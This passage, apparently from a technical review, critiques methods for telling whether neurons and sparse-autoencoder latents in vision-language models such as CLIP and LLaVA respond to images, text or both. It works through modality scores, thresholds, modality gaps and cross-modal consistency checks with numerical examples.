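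Because every pair counts equally, one very strong response has limited influence. Suppose a feature has activations of 9 on the image and 1 on the caption in one pair, and 0.1 on the image and 0.9 on the caption in each of two others. The ratios are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so their mean, the Modality Dominance Score, is 0.37, which leans towards text. The ratio of averages is instead 9.2 / 12 = 0.77, which leans towards images.

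For sparse latents, both activations are zero on most pairs, so the ratio is undefined. The score then depends on the rule for handling those pairs. For a latent that fires on 1% of the images and on no captions, skipping the undefined pairs gives a score of 1, counting them as 0.5 gives 0.505, and counting them as 0 gives 0.01. A paper that uses this score on sparse latents should report which rule it used.

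Yan and colleagues then sort the features by how many standard deviations (σ) each one's score lies from the average (μ). Features above μ + σ are image-dominant, features below μ − σ are text-dominant, and those in between are cross-modal. Because the cut-offs depend on the scores of all the features, a feature with a score of 0.6 could be image-dominant in one model and cross-modal in another. If the scores are normally distributed, about 68% of features will be labelled cross-modal in any model.

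The rule mislabels latents when scores cluster at both ends, as Papadimitriou and colleagues found they do. If 500 latents score 0.02 and 500 score 0.98, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.48, which puts the cut-offs at exactly 0.02 and 0.98. No latent lies beyond them, so the rule labels all 1,000 cross-modal even though each responds almost entirely to one modality. Fixed cut-offs, such as 0.2 and 0.8, would avoid this.

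The published results are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues describe most features as cross-modal, but one of their tables lists 426 image-dominant features, 554 text-dominant features and only 44 cross-modal features. These counts are impossible if the average and standard deviation come from the same 1,024 scores, because so many features on both sides would make the standard deviation larger than the rule assumes. The table probably uses a different cut-off. The paper's description of ordinary CLIP also changed between versions, from a distribution skewed towards text to one skewed towards images.

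Yan and colleagues picked two features at random from each group, and the examples make sense. The image-dominant ones fired on repetitive patterns and on ocean-blue objects, one of the text-dominant ones fired on emotional language, and one of the cross-modal ones fired on outdoor scenery. Six features are too few to show that the categories work in general.

### Counting strongly activated tokens in LLaVA

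Xu and colleagues labelled all 352,256 of their LLaVA-1.5 neurons by counting tokens instead of averaging over them. They used 23,000 samples from the model's own training data, each with a COCO photograph and a detailed description of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each neuron, find the 50 samples that produce its highest activations.
2. Mark a sample as visual-activated if more than 4 image tokens have activations above 2, and as text-activated if more than 2 text tokens have activations above 3.
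3. Call the sample "visual" if it passes only the image test, "text" if it passes only the text test, "multi-modal" if it passes both and "unknown" if it passes neither.
4. Treat the shares of the 50 samples as the neuron's probabilities of belonging to the four types.

A neuron with 30 visual samples, 5 text samples, 10 multi-modal samples and 5 unknown samples therefore has probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure on 458,752 neurons in InternVL 2.5, another generative vision-language model. The table shows how many neurons had a probability above 0.8 for each type.

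| Type | LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | InternVL 2.5 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multi-modal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | about 69% | about 70% |

Most neurons have no clear type under this rule and fall in the last row, which is by far the largest. When Xu and colleagues assigned every LLaVA neuron to its most probable type anyway, text neurons were the most common, and the other three types were about equally frequent. Forcing every neuron into a type makes the types look much more distinct than they are.

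To find which layers contain each type of neuron, the researchers selected the 3% of neurons with the highest probability for that type, about 10,000 neurons. Visual and text neurons were most common in the early and middle layers, and multi-modal neurons in the late layers. InternVL 2.5 showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models process each modality separately at first and combine them later. This is plausible, but by the late layers a text token can carry a lot of information copied from the image, which could also make neurons respond to both modalities.

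The image test requires a neuron to pass the relevant activation threshold on at least 5 of 576 tokens, or 0.9% of the image, while the text test requires at least 3 tokens, or 3% of a 100-token description. A neuron that passed the threshold on a random 1% of tokens in each modality would pass the image test in about 68% of samples and the text test in about 8%, so it would look visual despite having no preference. Real activations are not random in this way, but the example shows how the image test can be easier to pass.

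The text test also misses neurons that respond to a single word. If a neuron fires strongly only on the word "dog", and the description uses the word twice, the sample has 2 strongly activated text tokens and fails the test. Such a neuron could be labeled "unknown", which Xu and colleagues suggest may mean it is redundant. Their pruning test gives some reason to doubt this, because removing the neurons with at least a 60% probability of being unknown, 14.6% of the total, lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.3%, so unknown neurons matter less than average, but many of them still contribute.

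Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, measured how much a threshold can matter. They averaged each latent's activation separately over image patches and text tokens, and had a larger model describe what the top five samples in each modality had in common. A latent counted as multimodal if its two descriptions were similar enough according to both CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN. On the same activations, 223 of 249 latents (90%) passed at a similarity threshold of 0.70, 132 (53%) at 0.80 and 23 (9%) at 0.90. Lanza and colleagues chose 0.80 as a compromise.

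Xu and colleagues rescale each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10, where 10 is that neuron's maximum. The thresholds of 2 and 3 appear to refer to this scale. If they do, one extreme value can change a neuron's label. Suppose a neuron has a raw activation of 1.5 on hundreds of image patches and 10 on one unusual word. The patches score 1.5 after rescaling, which is below the image threshold. Without the samples that contain the word, the neuron's maximum might be 5, and the same patches would score 3 and pass.

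The top 50 samples are about 0.2% of the dataset and show only what activates a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 6 on dozens of sky patches in each of 5,000 photographs, and 10 on the word "accordion", which appears in only 60 descriptions but at least three times in each. Its top 50 samples all contain "accordion" and pass the text test. If sky is as common in those samples as elsewhere, about 11 of them also show sky, so the neuron is scored as 78% text and 22% multi-modal. Yet it responds to images in far more samples than it responds to text. Sampling from every level of activation, as Goh and colleagues did for a few CLIP neurons, would reveal this.

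All 23,000 descriptions are English prose about everyday photographs, so a neuron that responds mainly to computer code, French or diagrams gets its label from whatever weak activity it has on photographs and their descriptions. The dataset could also explain the difference between the two models in the table. Xu and colleagues attribute InternVL's larger share of visual neurons to its emphasis on visual data, but the samples come from LLaVA's training set. The number of tokens each model splits an image into could also affect how easily its neurons pass the image test.

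The most serious limitation is that the text in each sample describes the image and comes after it in the sequence. Xu and colleagues show neurons that fire on patches of doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts", and take the agreement as a sign that multi-modal neurons have consistent meanings. But attention may have copied information about the picture to the word's position, so the agreement could come from the picture alone. Samples with no image, or whose text describes a different image, would be a better test.

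Without controls that change the order of the input, the visual and text labels could also reflect position. For example, one of the text neurons that Xu and colleagues present fires consistently on the first word of each sentence, so it may track position in the sentence rather than any particular content.

### Comparing the features active for one class

A researcher can also take one concept and compare the sets of features it activates in each modality, rather than scoring each feature. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for ImageNet classes in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They trained an SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 while the model captioned images. For text, they asked the model a question such as "What is a clock?" without any image and recorded the active features. For images, they showed it a picture of a clock, asked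 for a description without naming the class, and recorded the features active during its response.

They then compared the most active 1% of latents on each side. The two sets overlapped substantially for nearly all the classes they examined. This design avoids one weakness in Xu and colleagues' data because the text side has no image to copy information from.

The image side is less clear-cut because its latents come from the response, not the image tokens, so both sides measure the model while it is producing text. A description of a clock and a definition of one will probably both mention hands, numbers and time. The overlap may show that LLaVA uses the same features to write about clocks whether a picture or a question prompted it. That would be a link between the modalities, but it wouldn't show that those features fire on the image patches where the clock appears.

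Two random sets of 320 latents from a dictionary of 32,000 would share about three by chance. Some of a larger overlap could still be unrelated to the class, because latents for English sentences, explanations or physical objects in general could be among the most active for every class. Comparing the picture of a clock with the definition of a whale would show how much of the overlap is unrelated to clocks. Olson and colleagues describe their result as a qualitative observation that still needs validation, and comparing mismatched classes would be a simple first step.

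## When the sparse autoencoder itself separates the modalities

The SAE affects which latents fire, so a latent that fires only on images may not show that the model keeps the visual version of a concept apart from the verbal one. The SAE's effect could also help explain why so many of the latents that Papadimitriou and colleagues scored respond to only one modality.

A modality split, where the same concept activates one latent in images and another in text, has two possible explanations. The model may use the same direction for the concept in both modalities, with the SAE's cut-off hiding it in one of them, or it may use a different direction in each.

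### The modality gap

Papadimitriou and colleagues found that in CLIP and SigLIP, two images or two captions have a higher cosine similarity on average than an image and a caption. Dhimoïla and colleagues summarize earlier work showing that the average image vector differs from the average text vector, and that a linear classifier can separate the two modalities perfectly. Proposed causes of this separation include networks' tendency to put all their outputs in a narrow cone, the dynamics of contrastive training, and badly matched pairs in the training data.

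A gap like this doesn't have to interfere with matching. Suppose every image vector is 0.8c + 0.6a, where c is a unit vector for the content and a is a unit vector common to all images. Every caption vector is 0.8c′ + 0.6b, where b is common to all captions. If a and b are at right angles to each other and to all content, the dot product of an image and a caption is 0.64 × (c · c′), which is 0.64 for a matching pair and 0 for an unrelated pair. So a and b don't affect the ranking. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

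In this example, "dog" has the same direction in photographs and captions, yet photograph vectors and caption vectors are easy to tell apart. A modality gap can therefore exist even when the concepts are fully shared.

### How a cut-off can hide a shared direction

Each latent has a raw score before the sparsifying step. With the constant set to zero, this score is the dot product of the input with the latent's encoder direction w.

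Suppose w mostly follows dog content, and that content adds 0.6 to the raw score for both a dog photograph and a caption about a dog. If w also leans slightly towards images, the constant parts a and b might add 0.1 for the photograph and subtract 0.1 for the caption. The raw scores are then 0.7 and 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, the latent fires on the photograph but not on the caption.

The cut-off greatly exaggerates a small difference. Images account for 0.7 / 1.2 = 58% of the raw scores, but for all of the activation that remains after the cut-off. Yet w is fairly close to perpendicular to the direction that separates images from captions, at an angle of about 76 degrees. The numbers here are invented, but Papadimitriou and colleagues describe and diagram this mechanism, which they call the SAE projection effect.

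Many SAEs have no fixed cut-off. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest scores for each input, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores as well as its own. Suppose k is 20 and a latent scores 0.6 on both a photograph and its caption. If the 20th-largest score is 0.55 for the photograph and 0.65 for the caption, the latent fires only on the photograph. Papadimitriou and colleagues used a variant, BatchTopK, that keeps the largest scores across a batch, so scores from images and captions in the same batch are ranked together.

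The caption still contains dog content, which the SAE must either leave out of its reconstruction or represent with another latent. If dog captions are common, training favours a separate latent that scores higher on captions. A difference of 0.2 in raw scores can therefore produce two dog latents, with modality scores of 1 and 0.

Researchers can test for this by recording the raw scores. In the example, captions about dogs score 0.5 and captions about other things score −0.1. The direction therefore distinguishes dog captions from other captions, even though the latent never fires on text.

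### Two checks on single-modality latents

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether each latent's direction encodes modality by using it as a linear classifier. They projected all the image and text vectors onto the direction and measured how accurately the resulting values separated the two. At 50% accuracy, the direction doesn't help distinguish images from text, while at 100% it separates them perfectly.

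A substantial share of these mostly single-modality latents scored close to 50%, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. Latents near 100% generally had high energy, but those less aligned with modality also held a significant share of the energy. The cut-off explanation predicts that latents can fire mostly for one modality even when their directions are nearly neutral between the two.

However, a direction can have low accuracy even when its content appears in only one modality. Suppose a direction represents lens flare, which appears in 1% of images and is never mentioned in captions, and all other inputs project to zero. The best classifier would label the flare images "image" and everything else "text". With equal numbers of images and captions, it would be right 50.5% of the time, even though the feature is entirely visual. Low accuracy can therefore rule out a direction that encodes modality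 in general, but not one that represents a rare concept found in only one modality.

Their other check looks for pairs of latents that link the modalities. The bridge score of latents i and j is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

One factor is latent i's activation on the image multiplied by latent j's activation on the caption, averaged over matched image-caption pairs. This measures co-activation. The other factor is the cosine similarity of the latents' dictionary directions.

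For example, suppose latent 1 fires only on photographs of surfboards and latent 2 only on captions that mention them. In a set of four image-caption pairs, two are about surfing. In both of those, latent 1 has an activation of 2.0 on the image and latent 2 has 1.5 on the caption. Neither fires on the other two pairs. The co-activation is (3 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5, and if the latents' directions have a cosine of 0.6, the bridge score is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Each latent's bridge score with itself is zero, because neither fires on both modalities.

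Papadimitriou and colleagues found that high-scoring links often join groups of related latents. The image concept for surfboards, for instance, connects to a diverse cluster of descriptions. They conclude that single-modality latents can jointly connect images with text.

One weakness of the score is that it uses a raw product instead of a correlation. Suppose one latent activates at 3 on every image, another activates at 3 on every caption, and their directions have a cosine of 0.1. Their bridge score is also 0.9, although neither carries any information about content. The score also favours common concepts, and it would be zero for two latents that represent the same concept in directions at right angles.

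### When the directions themselves differ

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the model itself often uses different directions. They write the vectors of an image and its caption as

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\phi_i \qquad\quad y = \Psi z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\psi_i$$

Here n is the number of concepts, and z_i ≥ 0 is the strength of concept i, which is the same in the image and the caption. The unit vectors φ_i and ψ_i are the concept's directions in images and in text. Each z_i is zero with probability s, independently of the others.

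They then ask which SAE would reconstruct both modalities best. If s is close to 1, an input with any active concepts usually has only one. The reconstruction error therefore depends mainly on how well the SAE can reconstruct each of the 2n directions separately. With at least 2n latents, it can give every direction its own latent and reconstruct each one perfectly. The remaining error shrinks faster than 1 − s as s approaches 1.

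In this ideal solution, a concept whose directions differ even slightly between the two modalities gets a separate latent for each, because the training loss doesn't reward using the same latent for both.

With fewer than 2n latents, some directions must share a latent. If two equally weighted directions with cosine ρ share one, the best direction for that latent is halfway between them, and each loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of its squared length. Suppose baseball's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58, while the image directions for baseball and cricket have a cosine of 0.80. Merging the two baseball directions loses 21% of each one's squared length, while merging the two image directions loses 10%. A shortage of latents could therefore produce one image latent for both sports while separating baseball in images from baseball in text.

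These results describe the best possible SAE, which training may not find. In one of their synthetic tests, Lee and colleagues used an SAE with 8,192 latents on data with only 3,072 directions, and it still tended to merge image and text directions that were close but not identical. The theory also assumes an encoder that keeps only one latent, whereas this SAE kept 16.

To test whether real models represent the same concept with different directions for images and text, the researchers trained separate SAEs on image and text vectors from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. Each SAE had 8,192 latents and kept eight active per input. They then correlated each image latent's activations with each text latent's across matched COCO pairs. They treated a high correlation as a sign that two latents represent the same concept, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between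 the two latents' dictionary directions.

Pairs with higher correlations tended to have smaller distances, but in all four models the distances stayed well above zero, even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8. Larger versions of the models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, a pair of baseball latents had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, and a pair of policeman latents had a distance of 0.50.

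The cosine distance of 0.42 between the baseball directions means they have a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. Two random directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within 0.1 of zero, so the baseball directions are clearly related, though far from identical.

Lee and colleagues also argue that a modality gap implies that some concept has different directions in the two modalities, because an image and its caption would have identical vectors if all the directions matched. This follows only because their formula contains nothing besides the shared code z. Adding one constant to image vectors and a different one to caption vectors creates a gap without changing any concept's direction, as in the dog example. Their synthetic data also include concepts found in only one modality, which would separate the vectors too.

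### Whether matching by co-activation creates the difference

Latents that fire together don't necessarily represent the same thing. Suppose an image latent fires on all ball-game pitches, which appear in 3% of image-caption pairs, and a text latent fires on mentions of baseball, which appear in 2%. If every baseball caption comes with a picture of a pitch, the correlation between the two on/off patterns is about 0.81. This would put the two latents in the highest group, even though a third of the pitches are for other sports. Some of the distance between the latents would reflect a difference in meaning.

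Matching can also fail for rare latents. With 8,192 latents on each side, there are 67 million possible pairs, so some latents that fire on only a few inputs may coincide by chance. A latent may also lack an exact equivalent, as in the surfboard example, where one image latent may correspond to several narrower text latents.

The separate SAEs could also introduce differences in direction. In the dog example, an SAE trained on images might learn 0.8c + 0.6a for "dog", while one trained on captions learns 0.8c + 0.6b. Their cosine distance would be 0.36, although the concept has direction c in both modalities. The SAEs that Lee and colleagues trained had bias terms that could absorb constants like a and b, but not visual details that accompany only some concepts, such as stadium lights in photographs of baseball. The result could be called a different direction for baseball or the same direction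 plus stadium lights, and the choice is partly a matter of definition.

Training noise is another possible source, since Papadimitriou and colleagues compared seeds and found that directions differed even between SAEs trained on the same vectors. They paired latents by similarity of direction, so pairing by co-activation would give larger distances. A fairer baseline would match two image SAEs by co-activation on the same images. A distance of 0.42 between modalities would be strong evidence for different directions if the baseball latents of the two image SAEs were 0.05 apart, but weak evidence if they were 0.35 apart.

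Lee and colleagues acknowledge that co-activation may be a less accurate guide when data are noisy or poorly matched. Their matches are generally meaningful, since matching makes the separate SAEs useful for retrieval, as shown below. Co-activation matching can therefore connect many related latents, but it can't establish how much of the distance between them comes from the model.

### Losses that encourage shared latents

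Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) show why modality splits matter in practice in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*. They trained a classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP's image vectors, then identified the SAE directions that contributed most to its decisions and named each one after the closest word or phrase in CLIP's space. The leading names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with a standard SAE, but "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with an SAE trained to share latents across modalities.

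Their method adds a penalty for each matched pair with image code z and text code w:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If the image and caption both activate the same latent at strength 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If they activate different latents at strength 1, it is 2, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty. During training, Kaushik and colleagues also hide the same random latents from both modalities, so both codes are limited to the same remaining set.

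One theorem shows that a fully split dictionary for aligned vectors can always be replaced by one that gives matched pairs overlapping codes. But the proof allows one extra dictionary direction for every training pair, which could mean millions of extra directions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an SAE of ordinary size can share latents between modalities without a tradeoff.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the method by comparing images' sparse codes with the codes of class names to classify the images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the method raised accuracy from 65.7% with a standard TopK SAE to 84.2%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 30.3% to 37.3%, still far below the 68.6% that CLIP's original vectors achieve. Modality splits also occur in CLAP, a joint-embedding model for audio and text. There, the method raised accuracy at identifying musical genres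 from 37.6% to 67.2%, compared with 71.0% for the original vectors.

Dhimoïla and colleagues use a different loss, based on their assumption that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in both modalities. The loss rewards high cosine similarity between the codes of matched images and captions, with a weight of about 0.0001. They tested it on six CLIP-style models. The share of variance that the SAE explained fell from 85.9% to 83.7% in the smaller CLIP model, and changed by at most 1.2 percentage points in the others.

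To measure the benefit, Dhimoïla and colleagues calculated the ratio between how much latents active in both modalities contributed to the match between images and captions and how much single-modality latents did. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.2 in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9 in the other models. They describe an increase of more than tenfold across models, but their published figures show this only for the smaller CLIP model.

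Removing the single-modality latents then reduced retrieval recall by at most 0.021 in five of the models. In the smaller CLIP model, recall still fell by 0.125, so some of its single-modality latents must have carried information that helps match images with text.

### Matching pursuit and separate dictionaries

The encoder in a matching-pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time. It selects the latent that best fits the input, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains. In the dog example, it might first select latents for the constant parts a and b. With those removed, the dog direction scores 0.6 on both the photograph and the caption, instead of 0.7 and 0.5. This could remove the unequal scores that cause the cut-off effect.

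*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that these SAEs have a much flatter distribution of modality scores than standard SAEs, with many latents in the middle. They also explain more variance at the same sparsity on image vectors from four vision models. The paper shows both results in graphs without exact values. The method also has drawbacks. It chooses latents one at a time, so an early choice can affect all the later ones, and the dictionary's directions overlap more than in a standard SAE.

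Matching pursuit also doesn't always produce shared latents. Dhimoïla and colleagues used it in their SAEs both with and without the extra loss. Without the loss, the ratio for the smaller CLIP model was 0.33, meaning single-modality latents still accounted for most of the match between images and captions.

Lee and colleagues instead train separate SAEs for images and text, then renumber the text latents. An algorithm pairs every text latent with one image latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible. Renumbering leaves all the directions unchanged, so it has no reconstruction cost. They compared the methods on CLIP vectors, using the same total number of parameters for each:

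| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text recall | Text-to-image recall | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE with the loss from Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE with the loss from Kaushik and colleagues | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
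| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

On COCO, the group-sparse loss raised reconstruction error by about 17%. Matching separate SAEs gave a lower error on the same dataset and more than doubled the group-sparse loss's recall, but didn't improve on its ImageNet accuracy. Recall here is the share of searches in which the correct caption or image came first, using only the sparse codes.

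The advantage is smaller in some other settings. With the larger OpenCLIP model, matched SAEs reached 27.4% image-to-text recall, compared with 26.5% for an ordinary shared SAE, but their ImageNet accuracy was lower, at 42.4% compared with 50.9%. The table may understate what the method of Dhimoïla and colleagues can achieve, because Lee and colleagues added its loss to a TopK SAE instead of a matching-pursuit one.

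Another option is to share latents across modalities but let each latent have a different direction in each one. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses one sparse encoder for image and text features, with separate decoders and a loss that aligns each latent's activity across matched image-text pairs. The autoencoder connects a vision model to a language model. The captioning results reflect the whole system, so they don't show how well the autoencoder solves the modality split.

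### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations are compatible, and a difference in direction can cause the cut-off effect. If baseball's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58, a latent pointing in the image direction scores 1.0 on baseball in images and 0.58 in text. A cut-off between those values would make the latent fire only on images. The disagreement is about whether one direction could represent the concept in both modalities without losing information.

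An SAE can fail even when one direction would be enough to represent a shared concept in both modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues built synthetic data from known concepts to imitate the similarities between CLIP's image and text vectors. When shared concepts had identical directions in both modalities, a standard SAE recovered their pattern of use with an accuracy of only 0.29, and adding the alignment loss raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed between modalities, both SAEs scored about 0.82. So a poor dictionary isn't evidence that the model uses different directions. Lee and colleagues found that a shared SAE did well on their own synthetic data when directions were identical, so the outcome probably depends on how the data and SAE are set up.

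The increase in reconstruction error from sharing a latent is more informative, but also has to be interpreted carefully. If a concept has one direction, sharing a latent should not increase the error. The small increases in most of the models tested by Dhimoïla and colleagues fit this, though their loss term has such a small weight that it may leave concepts with very different directions split. The group-sparse loss increases the error more, which seems to support different directions. However, that loss also penalizes activation itself, so it can worsen reconstruction by making activations too small even when the directions are identical.

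A more direct test would give the SAE a separate cut-off for each modality. If the cut-off explanation is right, a dog latent that fires only on images should start firing on dog captions, with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. If the directions differ, using the image direction to reconstruct the text version would leave a large error, about 66% of the concept's squared length at a cosine of 0.58. The SAEs that Kaushik and colleagues trained have separate biases for each modality, but they were also trained with the group-sparse loss, so comparing them with a standard SAE doesn't isolate the effect of the biases.

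Researchers could also subtract each modality's average vector before training, then compare the remaining differences between matched image and text directions across many concepts. If the directions differ in the same way for baseball, policemen and dogs, the difference is probably a general effect of modality. If the difference varies by concept, and is larger than the difference between matched directions from two SAEs trained on the same images, the explanation based on different directions becomes much stronger.

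Nearly all of this evidence comes from joint-embedding models. Dhimoïla et al. and Lee et al. both leave generative models such as LLaVA for future work.

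## Checking that a feature means the same thing in images and text

A latent that fires in both modalities can still stand for one thing in pictures and another in words. Suppose a researcher tests two latents on image patches and single words and gets these activations:

| | Patch of grass | Patch of a bench | "grass" | "bench" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Latent B | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

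If all four inputs are equally common, both latents have a modality score of 0.5. Latent B represents benches in both modalities, while latent A seems to represent grass in images and benches in text. Park benches usually stand on lawns, so latent A would fire somewhere in nearly every photograph of a park bench and pass a test that records only whether a latent fires on the photograph. Photographs of lawns without benches, or of benches on railway platforms, would distinguish the two latents.

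Even then, latent A could be a bench latent, because the vector at a grass patch can contain information about the rest of the picture. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-type models. They took latents whose labels named an object in the picture and checked whether the image token that activated each latent most was inside the object's bounding box. With the language model Gemma-2-2B, that token was inside the box 93% of the time when the image encoder was DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, but only 20% of the time when it was CLIP. A researcher could test latent A by editing the bench out of the photograph. If the activation on the grass disappears, the latent was responding to the bench.

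### Comparing the activating tokens

Lou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-V*, use a measure of agreement that needs no descriptions. For each latent, they find the K text tokens and the K image tokens that activate it most. They then take the model's own activation vectors at those tokens, pair them by rank, and average the cosine similarities:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{t_i \cdot v_i}{\|t_i\|\,\|v_i\|}$$

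Here t_i is the vector at the text token with the i-th highest activation, and v_i is the vector at the image token with the same rank. Latent B should get a higher score than latent A if the model represents pictures of benches and the word "bench" similarly.

The score is hard to interpret on its own because the tokens are all selected for activating the same latent, so their vectors tend to point partly in the same direction. If every vector has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction and they have nothing else in common, ω is 0.25 even for a latent like A. In a LLaVA-type model, image information copied to the word "bench" could also raise the similarity, even if the latent doesn't mean the same thing in images and text. A modality gap can lower scores.

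Pairing tokens with patches by rank adds some noise. Suppose a latent responds to both dogs and boats, in images and in text. If the top two text tokens are "dog", then "boat", and the top two patches show a boat, then a dog, the score compares "dog" with a boat and "boat" with a dog. Swapping the two patches would give a much higher score. Averaging over all K × K pairs would remove this dependence on order.

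Lou and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data, and most of their tests concern that use. In one test, they ranked the patches of ImageNet pictures by the summed ω of the latents active on each patch. Classification accuracy stayed close to 70% when they kept only the top quarter of the patches. But ranking patches by the number of active latents worked about as well, and that count doesn't use text at all. The test therefore shows that the SAE can find the informative parts of a picture, but gives little evidence about whether ω measures shared meaning.

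### Training latents to follow regions of an image

A latent that activates on a mix of benches, grass and shadows in images can't have one meaning that matches a word. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* describes a training method meant to reduce this mixing in images. The researchers trained SAEs with 114,688 latents on four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative vision-language model, using image and text tokens.

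They first divide each picture into 20 regions, grouping patches that attend strongly to each other and lie close together. Two extra penalties then encourage latents to follow these regions:

- One penalises a latent for firing in several regions. For each region, take the square root of the number of patches where the latent fires, add these up, and square the total. Four patches in one region give 2² = 4, while two patches in each of two regions give (1.41 + 1.41)² = 8.
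- The other encourages patches in the same region to share latents. It adds up the same square roots over all the latents active in a region. One latent that covers four patches costs 2, while four latents that cover one patch each cost 4.

The researchers measure the overlap between the patches where a latent fires and each region by dividing the number of patches in both by the number in either. If a latent fires on 20 patches, a region has 16, and 12 are in both, the overlap is 12/24 = 0.5. They keep each latent's highest overlap and average these values over all latents. At layer 15, the average was 0.516 with a standard SAE and 0.594 with the structured one.

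Some increase is unsurprising, because the scoring regions come from the same grouping procedure as the training regions. Hand-outlined regions would be a more independent test. The penalties also partly counteract each other. On its own, the penalty on firing in several regions raised the overlap but made patches within a region much less likely to share latents. With both penalties, such patches still shared fewer latents than with the standard SAE (0.153 compared with 0.199 on an overlap scale from 0 to 1).

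The paper also reports a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's activating examples are to one another. A separate model, SigLIP2, turns each example into a vector. In a simplified version, a latent with three examples whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would score 0.5. Among latents with a meaning in both modalities, the average score at layer 15 of the standard SAE was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. With structured training, the averages were 0.518 and 0.881.

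The researchers conclude that it is harder for SAEs to learn single-meaning latents for images than for text. This may be true, but comparing the two scores requires a baseline for each modality. If two unrelated pieces of text had an average similarity of 0.80 and two unrelated image regions 0.42, both scores would be about 0.07 above chance. High scores in both modalities also don't show that a latent means the same thing in each. Latent A would score very well in both, since all its image examples show grass and all its text examples contain "bench".

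### Describing each modality separately

Automated explanation has a language model describe what a feature's top examples have in common, separately for images and text. Lanza and colleagues compared the two descriptions using CLIP and ALIGN, while the structured SAE study uses a language model as the judge:

1. For each latent, collect ten images and ten captions that activate it strongly. For images, the ranking multiplies activation by region overlap.
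2. Mask everything except the active patches or words and their immediate neighbours.
3. Have a model describe each example separately. Qwen3-VL-8B describes the images, and Qwen3-30B describes the text.
4. Have Qwen3-30B summarise each set of ten descriptions in a short phrase, or report that they have nothing in common.
5. Have the same model score how well the image phrase and the text phrase match, from 0 to 1.

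The procedure produces a summary much more often when the examples are described before they are summarised. At layer 5, this two-stage method produced a summary in at least one modality for 98.8% of latents, compared with 66.4% when a model summarised all the examples directly. For a latent that fires on Big Ben, the direct method found nothing in common among the images, while the two-stage method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

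More answers don't necessarily mean more correct ones. One worked example in the summarising prompt has ten descriptions, of which four mention eyes or a surprised face, four say no description was possible, and two are about a giraffe's leg and straw. The example's answer is "human eye with expressive features". This standard is so low that the model can name a concept that explains fewer than half of the examples.

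The match score is also generous. The judge's instructions assign 1.0 to "dog" and a dog species, about 0.7 to "dog" and "dog tongue", and about 0.5 to two different breeds. Any score above 0 counts as consistent, so a latent that represents chihuahuas in images and malamutes in text would pass. The table shows the passing latents as a share of those with a meaning in both modalities, then as a share of all latents with a description. The last two columns are products of figures from the paper.

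| Layer | Two-modality latents, standard SAE | Two-modality latents, structured SAE | All described latents, standard SAE | All described latents, structured SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

Even by this generous standard, about two thirds of the latents that seemed to have a meaning in both modalities failed. This is the clearest evidence here that a latent can fire on both images and text without meaning the same thing in each. As in the grass and bench example, one of the paper's latents fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire", and another fires on city skylines and on descriptions of Pomeranians. The paper presents them as a visual feature for pugs and a textual feature for Pomeranians, and gives their other meanings in footnotes.

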